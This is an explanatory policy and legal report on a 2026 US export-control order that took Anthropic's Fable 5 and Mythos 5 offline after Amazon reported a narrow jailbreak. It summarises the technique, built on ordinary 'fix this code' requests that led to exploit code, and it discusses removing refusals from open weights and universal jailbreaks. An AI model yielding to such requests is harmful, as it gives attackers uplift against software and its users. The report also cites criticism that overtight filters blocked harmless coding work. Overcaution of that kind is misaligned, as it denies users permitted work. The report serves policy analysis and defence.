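The safeguards also still reduce performance somewhat. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for the less restricted Mythos 5.1. The gap of about five points is a rough measure of how much all the safeguards together lower the score on that test, although chance may account for part of it.

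### Why nobody can recall open weights

When Anthropic installs a new classifier, every user of Fable 5 gets it at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to switch.

Old versions of ordinary software cause a similar problem. But people who run a vulnerable web server have good reason to install the update because they are the likely victims, while someone who wants to misuse a language model benefits from keeping the old version.

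A patch cannot secure an open-weight model against an attacker who runs their own copy, because the attacker can leave the patch out. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small learned addition to a model's input that works somewhat like a software update. It reduced the success rate of three known attack methods on a Gemma model from 100% to zero. This could help a company stop its customers from misusing an open-weight model that it runs for them. Retraining the model to refuse is no more reliable against an attacker with their own copy, who can use the earlier weights or train the refusals away again.

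The publisher therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can test what the model does after someone has removed its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and offer the model only through its own servers while outsiders look for flaws. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to unlock. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI found that models trained without certain material on biological threats were hard to retrain into experts on it. Leaving out such material would be harder for cybersecurity, because a model that learns to write and debug software also learns much of what an attacker needs.

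After a model's weights are released, only partial measures remain. Companies that host the model can add their own classifiers, and download sites can remove the weights. This will stop some casual users but won't affect private copies. The most dependable defense against someone with a private copy is to fix the software vulnerabilities that the model can find.

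## Why might a government restrict access before a fix is ready?

Anthropic took about two weeks to train the classifier that fixed the flaw in Fable 5. A government that learns of a jailbreak before a fix is ready can leave the model online in the meantime, or cut off access and accept the consequences. In June, US officials cut off access about a day after Amazon's chief executive told them about the flaw.

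### The case for acting at once

Some of the harm from a jailbreak lasts after the developer has fixed it. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records, improving the model's classifier two weeks later will not get the records back. The attacker may also have left a hidden way into the network, and will still know about every software vulnerability the model found. A shutdown is easier to reverse, since the government can restore access with a letter. An official who doesn't know how dangerous a flaw is may reasonably choose to restrict access, because that decision is easier to undo if it turns out to be a mistake.

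A technique can also spread while the developer works on the fix. Amazon's technique depended on the words "fix this code", which anyone can remember and pass on. A request to fix code looks like ordinary work, so Anthropic could not easily have identified the attackers from its account records.

Officials may know things they can't publish, for example that a foreign intelligence service is already using the technique or that an important agency's systems are badly protected. One official hinted at the second reason when they told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. If that was a motive in June, part of the purpose was to give agencies time to repair their own software, and Anthropic couldn't judge how long they needed. But officials can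 appeal to secret evidence just as easily when their case is weak.

A government might also act because the developer has a conflict of interest. Anthropic was judging the seriousness of a flaw in its own product, and it would lose money if it judged the flaw serious. Herrera and Nolan report that it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, so a long shutdown would have come at a very bad time. The company may still have judged the flaw honestly and correctly, but governments don't usually let a carmaker decide alone whether faulty brakes require a recall.

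Finally, Anthropic itself had called the model dangerous. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he would not take the model down to deal with a known flaw. In a public statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Fable was "Mythos with guardrails", and that if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's cyber abilities will get them.

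Mowshowitz replies that Sacks treats every vulnerability, however small, as one the developer must patch, although no usable language model is free of them. This seems right. Anthropic had said that Mythos was dangerous without safeguards, but that doesn't mean every gap in the safeguards is dangerous. Its warnings give officials good reason to investigate a gap quickly, but they don't show how large the gap is.

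### The case for waiting

A restriction takes the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in important software before the shutdown, according to Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Such vulnerabilities exist whether or not the model is online, so if defenders stop looking for them, attackers have more time to find them first.

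Attackers, meanwhile, can switch to another model. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. The demonstration doesn't establish how such an attack would go against a well-defended network, but it shows that an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could still get help from a weaker model. Cody argues that the order did little for security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available. If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, he is right about the easy examples in Amazon's report. His argument is weaker for exploit writing, where Mythos-class models were months ahead.

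Cody also thinks that export controls on software generally fail. In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls, because officials could not stop published mathematics from spreading. Cody says controls on advanced chips work better because chips are heavy and few companies make them, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. This is a good objection to controls on open-weight models, but Anthropic never published the file for Fable 5, so the company could still switch the model off.

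Moussouris draws a different lesson from the encryption dispute. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that companies complied with the controls by shipping browsers and web services with weak encryption, which made it easier to steal data. She fears that US developers will now adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid a similar order. Other experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) worry that developers will remove abilities that defenders already rely on. The repair to Fable 5 did block more harmless coding requests, at least at first, but neither source shows that other companies changed their models because of the order.

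Restricting a model may also lead developers to tell the government less, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article. Anthropic had let officials test its safeguards before the launch and had said publicly that people would find jailbreaks, and officials later held that statement against it. A competitor could conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about known weaknesses. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" after this, and Anthropic eventually promised officials more early access. Developers may therefore show officials more of their models while putting less in writing about how dangerous they are.

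### An illustrative comparison

The arguments on both sides are easier to compare with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to switch off a model until the developer has a fix. The harm that a shutdown averts each day is:

attempted attacks per day × added chance of success × loss per successful attack

A jailbreak raises the chance of harm only to the extent that it helps attackers more than the best tool they could still use. The government compares this added harm with the harm from each day of lost access, including the work that users can't do and the vulnerabilities that defenders don't fix.

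| Attempts per day | Added chance of success | Loss per success | Harm averted per day | Cost of lost access per day | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | $50 million | $1 million | $5 million | Leave the model online |
| 20 | 0.005 | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million | Equal |
| 20 | 0.01 | $50 million | $10 million | $5 million | Switch it off |

The rows differ only in uplift, and that difference is enough to reverse the decision. Uplift is also the number Anthropic and the officials disagreed about most.

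In practice, officials have to act before they know the uplift. Suppose they believe it is either 0.001 or 0.01, and they give the higher figure a probability of *q*. The expected harm averted is then 1 + 9*q* million dollars a day, which exceeds $5 million when *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Officials can therefore have good reason to restrict access even if they think the flaw is slightly more likely than not to have the lower uplift. A 20% suspicion of the higher uplift isn't enough with these numbers, and a quick test that moves *q* well away from 44% would be very useful.

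The time needed for a fix doesn't change whether a shutdown is the right choice, though a longer wait makes the wrong choice more harmful. If the fix takes *T* days, the shutdown prevents *T* times the daily harm from the flaw and gives up *T* times the daily benefit of access. *T* multiplies both sides, so it cancels when they are compared.

This stops being true if a shutdown has one-off costs, such as foreign customers who cancel their contracts permanently. In the high-uplift case, a shutdown saves a net $5 million a day, so with a one-off cost of $60 million it would have to last more than 12 days to save money overall. If the developer can fix the flaw in three days, it is cheaper to leave the model online, even though the flaw is dangerous.

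The time needed for a fix also matters if the technique spreads. In the low-uplift case, the harm starts at $1 million a day. If the number of attempts doubles every three days, the total harm over nine days is $21 million, while lost access would cost $45 million, so the model should stay online. Over 15 days, the harm is $93 million and lost access would cost $75 million, so switching the model off is better. A government that could watch the technique spread would do better still by waiting until the tenth day, when the daily harm first exceeds the $5 million daily cost of lost access. But victims often discover a break-in long after it happens, so officials may not see the increase in time.

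The comparison does not reflect that the people who lose access to a model are mostly not the people an attacker would have harmed. It also treats one loss of $5 billion as no worse than a hundred losses of $50 million. Many officials would consider the single large loss worse, especially if it were a failure of the banking system.

### Would the same standard halt every new model?

In Anthropic's statement of 12 June, the company said that recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would, if applied across the industry, "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is its most far-reaching argument against the order, and it rests on three assumptions:

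- Every frontier model has narrow jailbreaks.
- The standard is that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, however little uplift it gives and whatever the developer is doing to fix it.
- The government would apply this standard to every model, regardless of ability.

The first is among the best-supported claims in the field, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. An official could reject the other two. Officials had told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, and they acted as if that bar existed. AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April, which is a worse flaw than a narrow one, but the US government did not act against that model. An official could also say that the order responded to Anthropic's refusal to act, so a company that starts on a repair at once would not face such an order.

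Few models reached the level of Mythos in June, but frontier models keep improving, so a fixed capability bar will eventually apply to every new one. By 3 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks about its release, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). It was also unclear whether Mythos was unique. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* points out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and patching vulnerabilities.

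Whether a company can deliver a promised fix depends on what the government asks it to fix. Mowshowitz argues that a company can quickly fix one particular jailbreak, but cannot fix every jailbreak at that level and guarantee that nobody will ever find another. Press accounts disagreed about which of the two the officials wanted. The outcome was closer to the first, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a classifier against one technique.

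Anthropic is probably right about the strict standard, but the government did not apply it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released more capable models later in 2026. Anthropic's more modest objection is harder to answer. It wrote in a 30 June post that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and without one a developer can't tell in advance which flaw will lead a government to restrict its product.

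Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner warned customers to expect more such interventions. Gartner also called this the first time a government had blocked access to an AI model that customers were already using, but Italy's 2023 order against OpenAI came earlier.

### Why did the government act in June?

The order has four main explanations, and more than one can be true: technical alarm, a loss of trust during the talks, the lack of a more precise legal tool, and hostility left over from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

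There is good evidence that officials were sincerely worried. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests after Amazon's warning. Anthropic's engineers reportedly came to Washington wanting to show that they had already resolved the problem and were only fine-tuning the changes. CAISI and the NSA decided that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic had to do more. Another source described scores of meetings involving far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue. A government that only wanted to embarrass a company probably wouldn't have done so much work. But nobody has published the test results, and most of this account comes from one unnamed official.

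Alarm about Amazon's finding also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked. Officials may have included it because it uses the same weights as Fable 5. But its inclusion also fits the older worry about who had access to Mythos, and the Washington Post's report that the NSA wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo takes that report to mean that the order was ready in advance and Amazon's finding was the final reason to issue it. It adds that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. An account that gives Amazon's warning less weight is convenient for Amazon, but it could still be true.

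Officials most often cite a loss of trust. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the main problem was how lightly Anthropic took the flaw, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix it or pause access. An official told Axios that some people in the administration who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance were now having doubts: "They screwed us." If these accounts are accurate, officials might have tolerated a known jailbreak for a while as long as Anthropic was visibly working on it, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency that required an immediate shutdown.

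Anthropic's side denies that it refused to act. According to Politico, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Officials who already distrusted the company could have taken this for stalling.

The third explanation is that officials had no better tool. The executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, so it gave them no procedure for stopping a release. Axios concluded from its sources that the government had hastily used "a blunt instrument". However, the broad effect may have been intended. Amodei called Lutnick on the Friday night after realising that the letter would in effect force both models offline. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, officials deliberately used an export rule to shut the models down domestically. But the official was speaking three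 weeks later and may have wanted the result to look planned.

The administration's feud with Anthropic is the hardest explanation to test. On 3 March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", and that this raised serious questions about whether national security was the real reason for the order. Warner is a Democrat, but he took the danger seriously and had warned a Senate hearing about Mythos the day before.

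A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the controls, and Sacks wrote that people who connected the two were wrong. He also denied that the government was trying to control the wider industry. The evidence that the feud motivated the controls is circumstantial, and some evidence suggests that it didn't. Treasury Secretary Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked to re-engage Anthropic after the dispute. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and none of the commitments that Anthropic published in return concerns the Pentagon.

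The most likely account combines these. Officials were alarmed by what Mythos could do and by who might have it, and they no longer trusted Anthropic enough to accept its word that this flaw was minor. The Pentagon dispute probably added to that distrust, even if nobody mentioned it on the day. There is no good evidence that officials invented the security concern. When Lutnick confirmed that the controls were over, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). That explanation doesn't settle the matter, because it would fit any of the four accounts.

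### The open letter

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, published his open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", on Sunday 14 June. The letter, addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories included security specialists at Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia.

The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026), they also recommended that regulators consult industry and academia and make new rules through a democratic process. They wanted regulators to enforce the rules openly, give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems, and restrict a model no more than public safety requires.

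In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said officials were alarmed that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which shows that someone can exploit a given vulnerability. Security teams use proofs of concept to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can build on them too. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack, and that nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux's core code and ask for every security bug. Amazon was not claiming otherwise. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, so his account deserves some weight, but he had apparently not read Amazon's report.

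The letter's signatories argued that Fable 5 gave no unique uplift because AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. An official who believed this might decide to restrict more models. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes that the signatories also said nothing about Amazon being both the finder of the flaw and Anthropic's largest investor.

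Officials do not appear to have answered the letter's technical claims in public. The closest thing to a reply came from an unnamed source, who said the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Sacks had already said he did not believe the jailbreak was simple or minor, but gave no technical reason. When reporters asked about the wider criticism, White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration was working with industry leaders to balance innovation with national security. Lutnick first eased the controls 12 days after the letter, when Anthropic had made progress on its safeguards, and there is no sign that the letter influenced him.

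### How allies reacted

Foreign governments lost access without warning, although their users had no part in the dispute. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that this could happen to anyone who relied too heavily on certain models, and that "it is never a good idea to have one option".

Most of the other prominent critics were politicians outside government. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". According to Bracy, the British MP and former armed forces minister Al Carns said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so any pilots must have barely begun.

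Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the order can't have caused that policy, though it gave supporters a very good example. Rivals of the US may not gain much from the damage. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that downloadable Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. But he thought no other country was close enough to the US in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

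The order also undercut the administration's own trade policy. Since July 2025 the US government had been running a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, from chips to models. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. An industry source said that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off, but the consultant Joseph Hoefer suggested that the order might not be repeated. In the comparison above, this loss of trust is a one-off harm, and it could last for years after the 18 days. There are no public figures on how many customers left.

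### Did the suspension do or prevent any harm?

There is no public evidence that anyone used Amazon's technique in a real attack before or after the shutdown. An administration official told Axios that "the immediate crisis was averted" but did not say what the crisis was. An attack from those first three days could have gone unnoticed, or agencies could be keeping it secret, so the order may still have prevented harm. Without public evidence, though, nobody outside government can quantify the benefit.

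Moussouris concedes in Luta Security's later article that the shutdown had one small benefit, because it also inconvenienced Chinese developers who were distilling American models. She says they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models, but gives no evidence for this.

The harm to defenders is also hard to measure. If Glasswing found its 10,000 vulnerabilities at a steady pace between 7 April and 12 June, it found roughly 150 a day. The first US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, so at that rate about 2,000 discoveries would have been delayed. The true number is probably much lower. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so defenders could keep using Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Somebody also has to write and install a patch for each vulnerability, so a team with a backlog of unpatched bugs loses little if new ones arrive two weeks late.

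Defenders outside the United States waited longer. On 3 July, according to Axios, it was still unclear when and how Anthropic's models would reach allied countries, although Fable 5 was back online worldwide. By then Moussouris was criticising the repaired Fable 5, which handed more routine coding and debugging to the weaker Opus 4.8. She pointed out that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, so for them the stricter filter remained a loss after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards two months later, with Fable 5.1.

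## What legal powers do governments have to restrict a model?

The United States has no law designed for taking a dangerous language model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Congress wrote these mainly for goods and technical knowledge that leave the country, but the department applied them to a service people use over the internet. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. Its legality is unsettled because the customer who sued over it dropped the case before a judge ruled.

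### How US export control works

In the simplest case, an export is the shipment of an item out of the United States. The item doesn't have to be physical. A company that emails a machine's design to a factory abroad has exported technology. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set the rules for most civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

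An export licence is the government's permission for a particular export, often with conditions. Most exports don't need one. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and how the recipient will use it. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number, but even an unlisted item may need a licence if the buyer wants it for something like a missile programme. Exporting without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, which helps explain why Anthropic cut off its users within hours.

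Under the deemed-export rule, a company in California that gives controlled source code to a Canadian programmer in the next office is considered to have exported the code to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners who are permanent residents of the United States.

BIS usually creates a new licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, with no period for public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia disclosed one in August 2022, and BIS published rules for the whole industry about six weeks later. BIS published no general rule on access to models after the letter to Anthropic.

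Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make rules and how courts review them. A company that thinks an export order is unreasonable therefore can't challenge it on the usual grounds, and has to argue that the order went beyond what Congress authorised or violated the Constitution.

### The two authorities in the June letter

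Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report republished by News Times, he explained how to apply but not why the restrictions were necessary. He cited one statute and one regulation.

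The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), requires the Commerce Department to control emerging and foundational technologies once an interagency process has identified them as essential to national security. It also allows interim controls and lists as an example a notice to a single company, so Congress expected letters of this kind.

It is much less clear that anyone had properly identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as emerging technologies. The identification process has to include a period for public comment, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The department could cite its 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, which included artificial intelligence. But that list was very broad, and a court might not accept it as identifying two models that did not yet exist.

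The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports that could help foreign military-intelligence services. Paragraph (b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for any item covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if there is an unacceptable risk that it will end up with such a service or be used for its work. The countries concerned include China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including civilians in Canada and France.

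*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, concludes that the alleged military-intelligence risk has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do in an attack. But it finds no precedent for requiring a licence on this ground for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The government could reply that the regulation covers the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account that appears to belong to a Canadian company, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. This is a reasonable argument for restricting ordinary foreign users but a poor one for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knows who they are.

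### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both authorities apply only if something is exported. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer goes to France. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

| What might be controlled | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
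|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter covered the models, and did not say which answers were dangerous |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export control |

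Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would have let the public keep using Fable 5, but it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model when the company needed them to fix it.

The letter went much further by covering foreign people inside the United States. For the restriction to apply to them, their access must count as a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed analysis of this question, doubts that answering a prompt is a release.

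The essay relies partly on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that technology is released only if it is revealed. Under the rule, briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal its technology, and the mere possibility of access is not a release. For example, a foreign visitor who watches a machine running in a factory may learn nothing about how to build one. Users of Fable 5 are in a similar position because they see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

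BIS has also published guidance on cloud computing, in which customers use programs or computing power on someone else's machines. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on. Under this guidance, remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code to the user. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

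The Commerce Department might argue that a language model is different from rented computing power because Mythos 5 supplies the knowledge needed to write an exploit, whereas a customer who rents a server has to bring it. This difference is real, but it concerns what the answers contain and doesn't show that the user has received the model.

### Does distillation change the answer?

According to the Harvard essay, the government is likely to argue that giving users access to a model amounts to a release, because they can copy the model by distillation. Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers distilled Claude makes this danger hard to dismiss.

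The essay replies by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool converts it into object code, which computers run. Engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, though this is slow and difficult. Yet giving a foreign employee in the United States the object code is not a deemed export, because the deemed-export rule covers only source code and technology. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a deemed export just because the model could be distilled.

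This is a good argument about foreign people inside the United States, but it is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Those users don't receive Fable 5's object code either, though, so the government would have to show that something other than the model's answers left the country.

Distillation requires many answers from a model, so it could justify stricter identity checks or limits on accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests. But it is a weak reason to stop a foreign student from asking one question.

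### Can an answer be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggests avoiding the problem of release by treating the model's answer, which the user plainly receives, as technology. The EAR defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item that the rules cover, and an answer could meet that definition.

US rules already control some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If a foreign user got Fable 5 to explain how to build a tool for breaking into computers, the explanation could therefore need a licence, while a bug report to a program's maintainers might not. The same distinction would matter for the Amazon finding, in which Fable 5 mostly produced patches but in one case wrote code that demonstrated an exploit.

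The theory supports restricting a particular answer much better than it supports banning the whole model. As the Harvard essay points out, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. BIS has also said that possible access isn't a release, and a user has only possible access to an answer the model hasn't written yet. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required" where the statute has "necessary", so the government would have to show a close connection between the answer and a controlled item.

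Rozenshtein also sees this weakness. He thinks the government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right that other models could find everything the prompts revealed, the government would struggle to justify restricting every answer to prevent a few dangerous ones.

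Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter makes the case look weaker, because it cites a regulation about named countries and doesn't limit the order to dangerous answers. The government's position is strong for the weights and arguable for some answers. It conflicts with years of BIS guidance on ordinary use of a model.

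Companies can't safely ignore such an order while they wait for a court to decide. The law firm Steptoe told clients that giving a foreign national access to an export-controlled model counts as an export, even inside the United States. This advice is prudent for a company facing criminal penalties, but it assumes the government is right on the disputed point.

### Could another US law have worked better?

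The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have added certain models to its list of controlled items. The Biden administration came close in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but the listing was still in the regulations in June 2026. Lutnick did not cite the listing, which covered model weights, not ordinary use of the models.

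Mayer Brown suggests another category, 0Y521, which BIS uses for items it hasn't yet classified permanently. BIS could publish technical thresholds there, so every developer would know which models the government was worried about. This would be fairer than a private letter, but it wouldn't settle whether access to a listed model is an export.

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions. It covers many kinds of transaction with foreigners, and sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But Congress added an exception, the Berman Amendment, that stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. According to the Harvard essay, a model's answers might qualify.

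The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might be exempt from the EAR, because the regulations don't cover software already widely available to the public. This argument seems weak because millions of people could use the model, but none of them could download it. The exemption fits open-weight models much better.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech could limit any of these laws. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

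### The lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue over the order. A customer, Legion LegalTech Corp., which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged it in court. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion filed its case in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. The company said the order had cut off its software developers in Canada and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek a preliminary ruling to stop the government from enforcing it during the case.

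MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also invoked the exception for informational materials, but that exception belongs to the emergency powers act, and Lutnick had relied on a different statute.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion then dropped its claims. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never answered that question, so *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United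 States* is not a precedent for either side.

A court ruling on the next order may be hard to get too. An affected company has good reason to negotiate, because talks can restore its product within weeks, while a lawsuit may take years. If the talks succeed, the government withdraws the order and a court has little left to decide.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk and the technical tests behind the decision. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Duncan (2026) wrote in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's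 Anthropic restrictions* that the government had not yet given an official explanation.

The lawmakers also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that § 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, partly answered at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences but don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

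That may be correct for § 744.22, which lets BIS send such letters itself. It doesn't fully answer the lawmakers' question, because § 4817 requires several agencies to identify an emerging technology before the Commerce Department controls it. Identifying a technology is a separate process from approving a licence.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. Kessler would not confirm them. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He added that BIS does not make such assessments itself and pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. The government has not published any assessment from before the order, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing CAISI did in the day between Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter.

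Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes important policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement.

Kessler also made clear that the government might do this again. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how officials could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme. Kessler replied that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they ignore the scheme. His answer makes the scheme look less voluntary than it officially is, because a company that stays out could receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. The answer is also awkward for the administration, because Executive Order 14409, which created the scheme, rules out mandatory licensing.

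*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based his decision to lift the controls on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on releases. He reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke those promises or if circumstances changed, so Anthropic's commitments are only partly voluntary.

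### What the November rule on chips means for models

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule that covers remote access to chips but not to models. Chinese companies may not buy the most advanced American AI chips, so some rent time on the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS announced that the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

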